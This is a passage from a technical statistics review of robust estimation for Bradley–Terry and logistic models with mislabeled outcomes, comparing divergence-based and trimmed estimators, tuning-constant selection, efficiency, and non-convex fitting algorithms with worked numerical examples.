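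In a second experiment, the estimates also matched the scale of the true coefficients, but probably because two biases cancelled. With $\gamma=2$, true coefficients of 1, −1 and 1, and a common flip rate between 5% and 10%, the estimates averaged 0.999, −0.995 and 0.984. Flips at that rate shrink every apparent margin by at least 10%, so with unlimited data the estimates should be about 0.9 or less in absolute value. But small samples tend to inflate logistic coefficients, and the effective sample here is small because most of the 500 observations carry little weight at $\gamma=2$.

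Ren and colleagues extended the method to problems with more covariates than observations by adding a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero. One setting had 200 observations and 1,000 covariates, of which 16 mattered, and they flipped 5% of the labels for one outcome and 20% for the other.

| Method | Relevant covariates found (of 16) | Irrelevant ones selected | Coefficient error |
|---|---|---|---|
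| Ordinary logistic regression | 12.0 | 1.6 | 3.97 |
| Copas's method | 13.0 | 1.3 | 3.65 |
| Gamma-divergence | 15.2 | 0.04 | 2.54 |

On clean data, the gamma-divergence estimator had an error of 1.90, compared with 1.83 for ordinary logistic regression. The margins were again large, with a standard deviation above 4, because there were 16 true coefficients, all between 0.5 and 1.5.

Two other simulations allow a direct comparison with the density power divergence. Eguchi contaminated one of two classes with a distant cluster that made up 10% of that class. The root mean squared error was 0.76 for maximum likelihood, 0.44 for the gamma-divergence with $\gamma=0.8$ and 0.46 for the Brier score. On clean data the three errors were 0.34, 0.41 and 0.39. The two robust methods therefore performed similarly with and without contamination.

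Hayashi and Eguchi reversed 5% to 20% of the outcomes at random, without regard to the covariates, and found almost no difference between any of the methods. With 20% reversed and coefficients of 1 and −1, maximum likelihood predicted 80.7% of fresh outcomes correctly, the density power divergence at $\alpha=1$ 80.8%, and the gamma-divergence at $\gamma=1$ also 80.8%. The best possible figure is 81.5%. Their covariates were spread symmetrically, and random flips then shrink the maximum-likelihood coefficients with little change in their direction, so there was hardly anything to repair. (They list results for five coefficient sizes from 1/3 to 2, with accuracies near 81% throughout. The best possible accuracy would range from 65% to 90%, so the runs may all have used the same size.)

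### The Pima diabetes data

Hung and colleagues also analysed the real diagnoses in the Pima data. Ordinary logistic regression linked diabetes to the number of pregnancies, glucose, body mass index and family history. The gamma-divergence fit linked it to the same factors and also found blood pressure and insulin significant, although its confidence intervals were generally wider. Nobody knows which diagnoses are wrong, so we cannot tell from these data which fit is better.

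They then looked for the mislabeled women. For each woman, they simulated diagnoses from the fitted model and marked her as suspect if the simulated weight was as low as the actual one less than 1% of the time. Apart from the uncertainty in the coefficients, this amounts to marking every diagnosis with a fitted probability below 1%. For paired comparisons, it would mean marking every upset at a margin above 4.6.

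After reversing the suspect labels, they tested whether the covariates predict which women were suspect. Among women now counted as diabetic, the prediction was very good, with an area under the curve of 0.925 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They read this as a sign that body mass index and family history drive mislabeling. But a woman enters this group as a suspect only if her fitted risk exceeds about 99%, and the covariates determine the fitted risk. The covariates would therefore predict suspect status even if mislabeling had nothing to do with body mass index or family history.

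### Two versions for regression

In regression the normalization can happen in two places. The version that Hung and colleagues use, known as type 1, normalizes the two probabilities of each comparison separately. *Robust and Sparse Regression via γ-divergence*, which appeared in 2016, introduced type 2, which normalizes once for the whole data set. For comparisons it maximizes

$$\frac{\frac1N\sum_k u_k^{\gamma}}{\Big[\frac1N\sum_k\big(p_k^{1+\gamma}+q_k^{1+\gamma}\big)\Big]^{\gamma/(1+\gamma)}},$$

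where $u_k$ is the fitted probability of the recorded result.

Kawashima and Fujisawa (2018), in *On Difference Between Two Types of γ-divergence for Regression*, prove that the choice between the two types matters when the contamination rate varies with the covariates. Under type 1, a high rate in some region only gives that region less weight in the clean part of the criterion, which still peaks at the true parameters. Under type 2, the contamination reweights the numerator but not the denominator, so the peak moves away from them. The two types coincide in linear regression with constant error variance, because the normalizing sum is then the same for every observation. In a Bradley–Terry model, the sum $p^{1+\gamma}+q^{1+\gamma}$ varies with the matchup. It equals $2^{-\gamma}$ for an even match and approaches 1 as one side becomes nearly certain to win.

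Their simulation used logistic regression with 1,000 observations and five covariates. The outliers formed a remote cluster with a margin of about 40 and the wrong outcome. The table gives mean squared errors at $\gamma=1$.

| Share of outliers | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| 20% | 0.015 | 0.110 |
| 30% | 0.028 | 0.282 |
| 40% | 0.055 | 0.648 |

Type 1 has clearly smaller errors than type 2 here (the sentence introducing these results has this backwards), but its error also grows nearly eightfold. If the outliers replaced clean observations, the smaller clean sample would explain an increase of only about 50%.

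The weakness of type 2 is that errors in one part of a league can distort estimates in a separate part. For example, we can add two items, D and E, to the corrupted running example. They meet only each other, and D wins 88 of 100 correctly recorded comparisons. Type 1 correctly gives them a margin of 1.99, but type 2 at $\gamma=1$ gives 2.23. This happens because type 2 effectively fits one common multiple $\kappa f$ of the model to all comparisons. The flips between A and C lower $\kappa$ for all comparisons, so the D–E margin grows to compensate.

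The common factor $\kappa$ also gives an estimate of the contamination rate, $1-\kappa$. *Robust Estimation under Heavy Contamination using Enlarged Models* (Kanamori and Fujisawa, 2013) proposes estimating this rate together with the model's parameters to detect outliers. In the running example with 20 flips between A and C, type 2 at $\gamma=1$ gives an estimate of 8%, close to the actual 6.7%. With 10 flips in every pair, which leave almost no misfit, it gives an estimate below 1%, although the actual rate is 10%.

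## Choosing the tuning constant and the cost on clean data

Each robust estimator needs a constant: the clipping level $c$, the power $\alpha$ or $\gamma$, or the share of comparisons to trim. A setting that discounts lopsided comparisons more heavily protects better against errors in them, but it loses information when the records are right. The margin weight $a(m)$ determines how much information is lost.

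### The price of a margin weight

Take a model with one unknown number, such as the common step $s$ in the running example. The estimate solves

$$\sum_k a(m_k)\,(y_k-p_k)\,x_k=0,$$

where $x_k$ is the change in the margin per unit of $s$: 1 for neighbours and 2 for A against C. Write $\nu=p(1-p)$. On clean data each term has mean zero and variance $a^2\nu x^2$. A small increase in $s$ lowers the sum by $\sum a\nu x^2$ on average. (The accompanying change in $a$ has no average effect, because it multiplies a residual with mean zero.) In large samples the variance of the estimate is therefore $\sum a^2\nu x^2/(\sum a\nu x^2)^2$. For maximum likelihood, where $a=1$, it is $1/\sum\nu x^2$, and the ratio of the two is the efficiency:

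$$\text{efficiency}=\frac{\big(\sum a\,\nu x^2\big)^2}{\sum a^2\nu x^2\;\sum\nu x^2}.$$

Now average the weights $a$, counting each comparison in proportion to its information $\nu x^2$. The formula becomes

$$\frac{1}{\text{efficiency}}=1+\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of }a}{\text{mean of }a}\right)^2.$$

The squared term is the share of extra comparisons that the robust method needs to match maximum likelihood. It is zero when $a$ is the same for every comparison made, however small $a$ is, so the robust method needs no extra comparisons in a league of evenly matched items.

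At the true scores of the running example, the two neighbouring pairs supply 21.0 units of information about the step and the A–C pair supplies 7.1. With density power divergence at $\alpha=1$, an A–C comparison has 0.168 times the weight of a comparison between neighbours, and the efficiency is

$$\frac{(21.0+0.168\times7.07)^2}{(21.0+0.168^2\times7.07)\times28.06}=0.83.$$

The table sets the cost of each method beside its estimates on corrupted data. The true value in the last two columns is 2.

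| Method | Efficiency | Extra comparisons per 300 | Step, 20 A–C flips | A–B margin, 20 A–B flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1 | 0 | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| Bianco–Yohai, Croux–Haesbroeck loss, $c=0.5$ | 0.95 | 16 | 1.28 | 0.81 |
| Density power, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.90 | 33 | 1.35 | 0.81 |
| Huber clipping, $c=1.345$ | 0.90 | 34 | 1.37 | 0.80 |
| Density power, $\alpha=1$ | 0.83 | 63 | 1.59 | 0.79 |
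| Gamma-divergence, $\gamma=1$ | 0.81 | 71 | 1.73 | 0.77 |
| Gamma-divergence, $\gamma=2$ | 0.76 | 97 | 1.96 | 0.76 |
| A–C pair discarded | 0.75 | 101 | 1.99 | 0.75 |

A robust method's lower bias can outweigh its higher variance when the errors are results that the model makes unlikely, such as flips between A and C. One A–C flip lowers the estimated step by about 0.071 under maximum likelihood and 0.015 at $\alpha=1$. With two such flips, the mean squared error (squared bias plus variance) is 0.056 under maximum likelihood and 0.044 at $\alpha=1$. With only one, maximum likelihood is still slightly better. If the flips are between A and B, the robust methods have both higher variance and slightly larger bias, so maximum likelihood is better for any number of flips.

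The efficiency loss usually grows with the spread of margins, but only up to a point. At $\alpha=1$, the efficiency is 0.99 for true steps of 0.5, 0.91 for steps of 1, and 0.83 for steps of 2. It rises back to 0.91 for steps of 3, because A–C comparisons at a margin of 6 carry so little information that discounting them loses little efficiency. The spread also matters only among comparisons that inform the same score difference. When the comparison graph is a tree, all these estimators coincide with maximum likelihood, and the efficiency is 1 whatever the margins.

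With several unknown scores, the matrix formula $J^{+}KJ^{+}$ gives a separate efficiency for each gap. If the two steps in the running example can differ, the figures in the table apply to the A–C gap, while the A–B gap has efficiency 0.92 at $\alpha=1$. The large-sample formula seems accurate enough for moderate-sized samples. In a simulation by Hung and colleagues with 500 observations and $\gamma=2$, the estimated standard error of one coefficient averaged 0.323, and the actual standard deviation was 0.308.

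### Why trimming has no place in the table

Efficiency compares the variances of estimators that converge to the same value, but uncorrected trimming converges to a different one. A variance ratio does not measure the resulting bias. Dropping the two least probable results from the clean running example raises the step from 1.98 to 2.13. With 300 comparisons, that bias of 0.15 is smaller than the standard error of 0.19. With 3,000 comparisons and the same trimmed share, the standard error falls to 0.06 but the bias stays at 0.15, and collecting more comparisons would not reduce it.

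The bias-corrected and symmetric versions of trimming can avoid this problem, so the scale does apply to them. In the running example, both lose about as much efficiency on clean data as discarding the A–C pair does.

### Aiming at a fixed efficiency

The simplest rule is to choose the constant that gives a set efficiency on clean data, often 95%. The analyst gives up some precision in return for protection against contamination, without measuring how much contamination there is.

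The tuning constant has to be chosen using the margins in the data at hand. Huber clipping at 1.345 has 95% efficiency for linear regression with normal errors, but 90% in the running example. Reaching 95% in the example requires $c\approx3.9$, which gives no protection against the 20 A–C flips. The maximum-likelihood fit to the corrupted data has an A–C margin of 2.25, where an upset has a Pearson residual of 3.1. This is below $c$, so the method clips nothing and returns the maximum-likelihood estimate of 1.13.

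Estimators with equal efficiency on clean data can differ in how well they protect against flips. Density power divergence with $\alpha=0.3$ also has an efficiency of 95% and gives a step of 1.25, and the Croux–Haesbroeck loss gives 1.28. Protection differs because the flips shrink the fitted margins and it depends on the weights at those smaller margins, while efficiency depends on the weights at the true margins.

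### Minimising the estimated error

Warwick and Jones proposed in 2005 to estimate the mean squared error for each $\alpha$ and choose the smallest. Since the true scores are unknown, a pilot estimate $\hat s_P$ stands in for them:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MSE}}(\alpha)=\|\hat s_\alpha-\hat s_P\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\widehat{\operatorname{Cov}}(\hat s_\alpha).$$

The rule therefore assumes that the pilot is close to the truth. *Model Selection in a Composite Likelihood Framework Based on Density Power Divergence* warns that the chosen $\alpha$ may end up too close to the pilot's. Ghosh and Basu tried several pilots on their data sets, with these results:

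| Data | Pilot 0 | Pilot 0.1 | Pilot 0.3 | Pilot 0.5 | Pilot 0.7 | Pilot 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukemia | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Breathing | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| Carrots | 0 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.95 |

For the carrot data, the rule selects $\alpha = 0.55$, close to the pilot value of 0.5. This choice is puzzling because the standard errors rise with $\alpha$ and the estimated bias is zero at 0.5. Recommendations for the pilot differ. Ghosh and Basu recommend 0.5, *Robust and Efficient Estimation in Ordinal Response Models* (2022) and Kalogridis and colleagues use 1, and *Power divergence approach for one-shot device testing under competing risks* (2020) favours a moderate value.

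Basak, Basu and Jones (2021), in *On the ‘optimal’ density power divergence tuning parameter*, proposed repeating the procedure, using each chosen estimate as the next pilot until the choice stops changing. According to *Robust inference for intermittently-monitored step-stress tests under Weibull lifetime distributions* (2022), they found that in many models all robust pilots from the density power family lead to the same final value. The iterated rule is still in use, for example in *Checking the Cumulative Exposure Model* (2026).

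The iterated rule has a serious weakness for Bradley–Terry scores. The squared difference is zero at the pilot's $\alpha$ and almost flat nearby, so a small change in $\alpha$ affects the criterion only through the variance. If the estimated variance rises with $\alpha$, a slightly smaller $\alpha$ always lowers the criterion. The iteration then keeps reducing $\alpha$ until the estimated variance stops falling, or until a further step would make the estimate jump, as happens in the leukemia data between $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.1$.

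With normal data this works well, because outliers inflate the estimated variance when $\alpha$ is too small. Flips reduce it instead, because they shrink the margins. In the running example with 20 A–C flips, the estimated variance of the step is 0.014 at $\alpha=0$, 0.019 at 0.5 and 0.028 at 1. The iteration ends at maximum likelihood ($\alpha=0$) on a grid with steps of 0.01, but stays at whatever pilot it started from when the steps are 0.2.

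The rule does better when the errors are extreme. Kalogridis (2023), in *Robust and Adaptive Functional Logistic Regression*, applied it to yes-or-no outcomes that depend on a whole curve, with a pilot of 2 and a penalty on rough coefficient functions. He simulated 1,000 data sets of 400 observations and contaminated them by multiplying some curves by five and reversing their outcomes. The table gives the median squared errors for the simplest of three coefficient functions.

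| Share contaminated | Maximum likelihood | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ | Iterated choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.385 | 0.482 | 0.401 | 0.389 |
| 1% | 2.40 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 8.65 | 1.26 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 6.67 | 5.33 | 2.32 | 2.31 |

The iterated choice loses almost no accuracy on clean data and matches the best fixed constant otherwise. With two outcomes, the margin weights at $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha=2$ are proportional, so the estimates would be identical without a penalty, although Kalogridis regards $\alpha=1$ as less robust. The gap between the two columns probably comes from the choice of penalty, because the loss is a third steeper at $\alpha=1$ and his criterion therefore favours a closer fit and less smoothing.

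### Choosing the most confident fit

Hung and colleagues have a rule for $\gamma$ that needs neither a pilot nor a variance. They start from an earlier proposal, which fixes a small reference value $\gamma_0=0.1$ and picks the $\gamma$ whose fit does best on the gamma-divergence criterion at $\gamma_0$. On the data used for fitting, the winner is by construction $\gamma_0$ itself, if the search includes it. They replace each observation's contribution with its expected value under the fitted model and maximise

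$$\frac1n\sum_k\big(p_k^{1+\gamma_0}+q_k^{1+\gamma_0}\big)^{1/(1+\gamma_0)}.$$

Each term rises from 0.94 for an even match to 1 for a certain win. The recorded results enter only through the fit, so the rule selects for fits with lopsided win probabilities.

This makes sense if errors mainly compress the scores. In the running example with 20 A–C flips, the step grows with $\gamma$, and the rule correctly picks the largest value available. With 20 A–B flips, maximum likelihood has the widest margins, and the rule picks the smallest $\gamma$, which is again the best available. But on the clean counts the step is 1.98 under maximum likelihood and 1.99 at $\gamma=2$, and the rule gives up a quarter of the efficiency for that trivial difference. In a small sample, it could also favour a fit that is close to separation.

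Hung and colleagues simulated mislabeled outcomes and found that the rule gave somewhat larger values than a clean validation set did. With constant flip rates, the rule averaged 1.26 and the validation set 0.97 when both rates were 5%, and the averages were 1.76 and 1.20 when one rate rose to 50%. They report that the resulting loss of predictive accuracy was not large.

### Score-based selection

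Sugasawa and Yonekura (2021), in *On Selection Criteria for the Tuning Parameter in Robust Divergence*, treat the exponential of the negative robust loss as a probability model that need not sum to one. They choose the tuning constant that gives this model the best Hyvärinen score on the data. The score uses only derivatives with respect to the observation, so it doesn't depend on the normalizing constant.

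They compared their rule with both versions of the Warwick–Jones rule on normal data, where they shifted up to 15% of the observations by seven standard deviations. The errors below are root mean squared errors of the estimated mean, in hundredths of a standard deviation.

| | Score-based | Warwick–Jones | Iterated | Fixed 0.1 | Fixed 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average constant, clean | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
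| Error, clean | 10.3 | 10.6 | 10.3 | 10.2 | 11.0 |
| Average constant, 15% outliers | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Error, 15% outliers | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 82.6 | 11.8 |

The choice among the three rules hardly matters here. Setting the constant too low does far more harm than setting it too high, which loses a few percent. The iterated rule succeeds on such data because the estimated variance is smallest near the constant it picks. With 15% outliers, the average length of the confidence intervals is 100 at a constant of 0.1, 43 at 0.3 and 45 at 0.5.

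Wins and losses are discrete, so derivatives can't be taken with respect to them. Sugasawa and Yonekura suggest using finite differences instead for discrete data, but leave this to future work. Two later papers on other kinds of discrete data, *Exponential-polynomial divergence based inference for nondestructive one-shot devices under progressive stress model* (2025) and *Inequality Constrained Minimum Density Power Divergence Estimation in Panel Count Data* (2025), use generalized forms of score matching.

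The idea itself has a problem when there are only two outcomes. Under the density power loss, the unnormalized model implies a win probability of $\sigma\big((p^\alpha-q^\alpha)/\alpha\big)$. At $\alpha=1$ and a margin of 4, this is 72%, while the fitted probability is 98%. A score that compares these implied probabilities with the results will therefore penalise a large $\alpha$ when there are strong favourites, even if the data are clean. In the running example with 20 A–C flips, the squared gaps between the implied and recorded win rates sum to 0.047 at $\alpha=0$ and 0.101 at $\alpha=1$, so minimising squared error would lead to maximum likelihood.

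### Choosing the trimmed share

Trimming needs an estimate of how many records are wrong. Maximising the trimmed likelihood cannot provide one, because dropping another upset always raises the likelihood. One option is to use the contamination rate estimated by a type 2 gamma-divergence fit, although this estimate misses errors that cause no misfit. In the running example with 20 A–C flips, the estimate is 8%, so we trim 24 of the 300 comparisons. This gives steps of 2.29 and 2.09, which is a good result for such a crude rule.

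### Cross-validation

Sugasawa and Yonekura remark that cross-validation, the usual machine-learning method for making all these choices, is not straightforward under contamination. Cross-validation fits the model on part of the data with several constants and keeps the constant that best predicts the rest. The held-out comparisons contain the same kinds of errors as the data used for fitting, so a constant scores better if its fit also predicts the errors.

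The next table gives the log-likelihood of 300 held-out comparisons, first with the same 20 A–C flips as in the training data and then with correct records.

| Fit | Step | Corrupted validation data | Clean validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1.13 | −142.8 | −97.7 |
| Density power, $\alpha=1$ | 1.59 | −149.3 | −85.7 |
| True scores | 2 | −163.2 | −83.2 |

The corrupted validation data put the three fits in exactly the wrong order, and more data of the same kind would make the wrong choice more certain. Counting correct predictions instead doesn't help, because all three fits rank the items A, B, C and so predict the same winners. A bounded loss would reduce the bias, but it has its own tuning constant.

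A small set of carefully checked comparisons avoids the problem. On correct records, the log-likelihood per comparison is on average 0.040 higher under the fit with $\alpha=1$ than under maximum likelihood, and the standard deviation of this difference is 0.144. With about 50 checked comparisons, spread evenly over the three pairs, the expected difference would be twice its standard error.

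## Non-convexity and computation

Fitting Bradley–Terry scores by maximum likelihood is easy because the objective is convex, so the starting point doesn't affect the solution. Most of the robust estimators have non-convex objectives, which can have several local minima, so the estimated scores may depend on where the algorithm started.

### Why the likelihood is convex and a redescending loss is not

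A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never falls below the graph. The loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ is convex because its curvature, $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, is positive everywhere. The signed margin $m$ is a difference between two scores, so the total loss is also convex in the scores, and any local minimum is global.

Under a redescending loss, an upset's influence on the fit fades as the model assigns it a lower probability. The loss must therefore level off, and a curve that rises and then levels off is not convex. The table shows one comparison as its signed margin $m$ falls. The robust losses are $2(1-\sigma(m))^2$ for the density power divergence at $\alpha=1$ and $1-\sigma(2m)^{1/2}$ for the gamma-divergence at $\gamma=1$, both shifted so that a win predicted with certainty has zero loss.

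| Signed margin | Maximum likelihood | $\alpha=1$ | $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 1.55 | 0.87 |
| −4 | 4.02 | 1.93 | 0.98 |
| −6 | 6.00 | 1.99 | 1.00 |

At $\alpha=1$ the loss is convex only for signed margins above −0.69, where the pull peaks.

*Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2020) proves that convex losses can limit the accuracy of linear classifiers when the covariates are normally distributed. If the best classifier has error rate $\text{opt}$ and the flipped labels belong to points far from the origin, minimizing any convex, non-decreasing loss can give an error of order $\text{opt}\sqrt{\log(1/\text{opt})}$. A non-convex loss achieves order $\text{opt}$.

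### Two local solutions

We add a newcomer, D, to the running example, with a true score of 2, the same as A's. We assume that thousands of other comparisons have settled A's score at 2 and C's at −2, so only D's score, $d$, is left to estimate. D has won 21 of 42 comparisons with A. D has also beaten C in 98 of 100 comparisons, but 28 of those wins were recorded as losses, leaving only 70 recorded wins.

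The two groups of results contradict each other. The record against A alone gives $d=2$, and the record against C alone gives $d=-1.15$. At $\alpha=1$, the robust method minimizes the squared misfit

$$42\,\big(\sigma(d-2)-0.5\big)^2+100\,\big(\sigma(d+2)-0.7\big)^2 .$$

| D's score | Negative log-likelihood | Squared misfit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 154.1 | 13.8 |
| −0.91 | 125.0 | 8.7 (local minimum) |
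| −0.14 | 119.9 (minimum) | 9.3 |
| 0.17 | 120.6 | 9.4 (local maximum) |
| 1.76 | 144.5 | 7.8 (global minimum) |
| 3 | 184.8 | 10.8 |

Maximum likelihood has one solution, which fits neither group of results. The robust objective has a good solution at 1.76, which heavily downweights the false losses to C, and a bad one at −0.91, which heavily downweights the genuine results against A.

Ten such newcomers would give $2^{10}=1{,}024$ local solutions, because each one's estimate could converge to either of two values. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) uses the same construction for a single artificial neuron. Two minima per coordinate combine into $2^d$ minima in $d$ dimensions, and the probability of starting near a bad one approaches 1 exponentially fast as $d$ grows. The newcomers are easier to handle because an analyst can fit them one at a time.

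### When non-convexity is harmless

With unlimited clean data, none of this happens. Every Fisher-consistent estimator of the kind discussed here multiplies a comparison's residual by a margin weight $a(m)$. If $m_0$ is a pair's true margin, moving the scores straight towards their true values lowers the objective at a rate proportional to

$$\sum n\,a(m)\,\big(\sigma(m)-\sigma(m_0)\big)\,(m-m_0).$$

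No term can be negative, because $\sigma$ is increasing. The true parameter vector is therefore the only stationary point if the weights are positive and the comparison graph is connected. Other stationary points can arise only when the observed results deviate from the model, either through errors or by chance in a small sample.

Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, studied the squared loss, which is the case $\alpha=1$. They proved that in a correctly specified logistic model with $d$ covariates, if the sample size exceeds a constant times $d\log d$, the empirical loss has a single local minimum with high probability, and gradient descent reaches it from any start. The theorem does not cover false labels beyond the model's own randomness. They also ran gradient descent from 10 random starts on each of 100 simulated data sets per setting.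 The share of data sets on which all starts reached the same solution jumped from near 0 to near 1 as the sample size passed a threshold of roughly that order.

Random flips need not create new minima either. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) considers the loss $\ell(m)=1-\sigma(m)$, for which $\ell(m)+\ell(-m)=1$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels flips at random, the expected loss becomes $(1-\varepsilon)\ell(m)+\varepsilon\ell(-m)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\ell(m)$, which has the same minima as the loss without flips. As noted earlier, though, this loss cannot recover the scale of the scores. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) proves that, with few covariates, a likelihood that includes the flip rates has a unique stationary point within a bounded region with high probability.

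The newcomer's 28 flips are different because they all fall in one pair. Robust estimation can help most with errors concentrated like this, but these are also the errors that create competing solutions.

### Reweighted fitting

The simplest algorithm for a margin-weight estimator uses ordinary Bradley–Terry software repeatedly:

1. Choose starting scores.
2. Compute each pair's margin and its weight $a(m)$.
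3. Multiply the pair's win counts by that weight and fit the ordinary model to the weighted counts.
4. Return to step 2 with the new scores, and stop when they no longer change.

In the running example with 20 A–C flips and $\alpha=1$, the fitted step starts at the maximum-likelihood value of 1.13, rises to 1.41, 1.53 and then 1.57, and converges to 1.59.

Step 3 is a convex problem whose gradient at the current scores is proportional to that of the robust objective, so moving toward the new fit initially lowers the robust objective. If the full move overshoots, the analyst halves it until the objective falls. A plain Newton method is less safe because the robust objective can have negative curvature.

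### Majorise–minimise updates

At each iteration, a majorise–minimise algorithm replaces the objective with a simpler function that equals it at the current scores and lies above it everywhere else. Minimising this function never increases the objective. For a maximisation problem, the algorithm instead maximises a simpler function that lies below the objective.

Zermelo's original algorithm for the Bradley–Terry model is of this type. Write $\pi_i=e^{s_i}$, and let $W_i$ be the number of wins of item $i$. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) uses the algorithm to rank research proposals:

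1. Give every item the same $\pi_i$.
2. Replace each $\pi_i$ with $W_i\big/\sum_j \frac{n_{ij}}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$.
3. Rescale the values so that they sum to 1.
4. Stop when no value changes by more than a relative $10^{-8}$, or after 10,000 iterations.

*Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou, 2019) shows that the number of iterations grows with the largest number of comparisons per item, divided by a measure of how well connected the comparison graph is. By this bound, 53 items compared only with their neighbours in a chain would need about 580 times as many iterations as 53 items with every pair compared equally often. Adding a prior distribution guarantees finite scores, but a weak prior can make convergence arbitrarily slow. Rescaling the scores suitably at each iteration prevents this slowdown.

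The gamma-divergence has a similar algorithm. Its criterion is a sum of terms $\exp\{\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\log\sigma((1+\gamma)m)\}$, and an exponential lies above its tangent. Replacing each exponential with its tangent leaves a weighted Bradley–Terry log-likelihood:

1. Give each recorded result the weight $w=\sigma((1+\gamma)m)^{\gamma/(1+\gamma)}$ at the current scores.
2. Fit the ordinary model to the weighted results.
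3. Divide the fitted scores by $1+\gamma$, and repeat.

These are the weights in the estimating equation of Hung and colleagues. In the running example at $\gamma=1$, the step goes from 1.13 to 1.34, then to 1.48, and gradually approaches 1.73. The criterion improves each time, but slowly.

*Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* (2025) derives majorise–minimise algorithms for both divergences in models of test answers. The derivation for the gamma-divergence requires $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The algorithms find a stationary point, which need not be the global minimum. An algorithm that always improves the objective can still end at −0.91 for the newcomer D.

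### Concentration steps for trimmed likelihood

For trimmed likelihood, Neykov and Müller adapted an algorithm from least trimmed squares. It alternates between fitting the scores and choosing the $h$ comparisons to keep:

1. Fit the scores to a subset of $h$ comparisons.
2. Compute the log-likelihood of every comparison under those scores, including those outside the subset.
3. Rank the comparisons and keep the $h$ with the highest log-likelihood.
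4. Refit the scores to the new subset, and repeat from step 2 until the total stops improving.

Steps 2 to 4 form a concentration step, which never lowers the total log-likelihood of the selected comparisons. Under the old scores, the new subset's total is at least as high as the old subset's, because it contains the $h$ comparisons with the highest likelihoods. Refitting the scores then cannot lower the total. There are finitely many subsets, so the process must stop. Neykov and Müller needed at most four or five steps in practice. In the simulations of *A General Family of Trimmed Estimators for Robust High-dimensional Data Analysis*, a related trimming algorithm was about as fast as the ordinary lasso, because the selected observations soon stopped changing.

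The stopping point may be a local optimum. A program that drops 20 comparisons from the clean running example, starting from the maximum-likelihood fit and breaking ties evenly, stops at steps of 3.42, where all remaining upsets are equally improbable. As shown earlier, other subsets have a higher trimmed likelihood but an infinite score, so a more thorough search would make the scores worse.

Restarts are the standard defence against local optima. *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets* (2013) draws 500 random subsets of three observations, since a small subset is less likely to contain outliers. It takes two concentration steps from each and continues with the best ten until they converge. For logistic regression, *Robust and sparse estimation methods for high dimensional linear and logistic regression* draws four observations, two with each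 outcome, and keeps the two outcomes in their original proportions at every step.

Keeping those proportions makes no sense for paired comparisons, because the outcome records whether the first-named item won, and which item comes first is arbitrary. That method also ranks candidate subsets partly by how well they separate the two outcomes, which in a Bradley–Terry model favours subsets with infinite scores.

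### Starting subsets for comparisons

A few randomly chosen comparisons cannot provide starting scores for all the items, because the subset must connect every item and, for the scores to be finite, satisfy Ford's condition. With single results, Ford's condition requires at least as many comparisons as items, and the smallest subset that satisfies it is a closed loop in which each item beats the next. Every item then has one win and one loss, so the starting scores are all equal and uninformative.

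Starting from whole pairs works better. If the chosen pairs form a tree and each item in a pair has beaten the other at least once, the scores follow directly from the log-odds. A small penalty on large scores keeps them finite when one item has won every comparison in a pair. D's score has two such starting values, 2 and −1.15, which lead to the two local minima. The objective is lower at 1.76, so that is the better solution.

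For grouped data, Neykov and Müller recommend starting subsets of $\mathcal N(X)+1$ groups, the smallest size at which every subset determines all the coefficients. When every pair of 53 items is compared, this is 1,327 of the 1,378 pairs, so if 52 pairs are bad, every such subset includes at least one of them. A spanning tree determines all the coefficients with only 52 pairs. If 10% of the pairs are bad, about 1,100 random trees give a 99% chance of at least one start with no bad pairs, but if 20% are bad, it takes about 500,000.

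The algorithm needs the usual constraint on the scores, such as a sum of zero, from any starting point. With a bounded loss, it may also need a penalty, even from a good starting point. Mei and colleagues restrict the search to a bounded region because the gradient vanishes as the coefficients go to infinity.

### The Croux–Haesbroeck algorithm

For the Bianco–Yohai estimator, Croux and Haesbroeck treat the direction of the coefficient vector separately from its length. In a Bradley–Terry model, the direction determines the order of the items and the relative sizes of the gaps, and the length determines how far apart the scores are. The R code by Croux and colleagues proceeds as follows:

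1. Fit a starting vector by maximum likelihood, leaving out observations with outlying covariates. Write it as $\xi/\tau$, where $\xi$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is a scale.
2. Keep $\xi$ fixed and search for the $\tau$ between 0 and 1,000 that minimizes the objective.
3. If $\tau$ is below 0.0001, stop and report an explosion, because the coefficient vector would be longer than 10,000.
4. Otherwise, compute the gradient, remove the part that points along $\xi$, and move $\xi$ downhill.
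5. If the objective rises, halve the move, up to ten times. If it still rises, accept the current solution. Otherwise return to step 2.

Step 3 checks that a solution exists. The *BYlogreg* documentation, by Croux, Haesbroeck and Maechler, calls a failure of this check an implosion, because the coefficients grow as the scale shrinks. For paired comparisons, an analyst can check more directly by testing the win–loss graph against Ford's condition, which determines whether the estimate is finite, before fitting anything.

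The starting fit also needs changing. Its search for outlying covariates, which Víctor Yohai added in 2018, suits numerical measurements. But in a large league, each item's column of the design matrix is zero in almost every row, so it has no meaningful spread against which to judge outliers.

### Choosing where to start

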